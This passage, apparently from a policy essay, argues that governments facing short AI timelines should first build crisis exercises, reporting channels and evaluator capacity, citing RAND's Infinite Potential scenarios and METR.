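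However, the stronger plans depend on the weaker measures. A government can't enforce a slowdown without people who understand what the laboratories are doing, and it can't verify a treaty without inspectors. Planning may also reduce the danger of improvised decisions, since officials who have rehearsed an AI crisis might act faster and make fewer mistakes in a real one. In one scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, run six times, players had to work out what such a crisis meant for national security and recommend a response to the President.

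The shortest timelines therefore affect which measures should come first more than which are worth taking. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, an office that takes two years to build will be late, but exercises and reporting channels could be ready within months. A government should then start with the exercises and reporting channels, and hire experienced evaluators from organisations such as METR while it trains its own.
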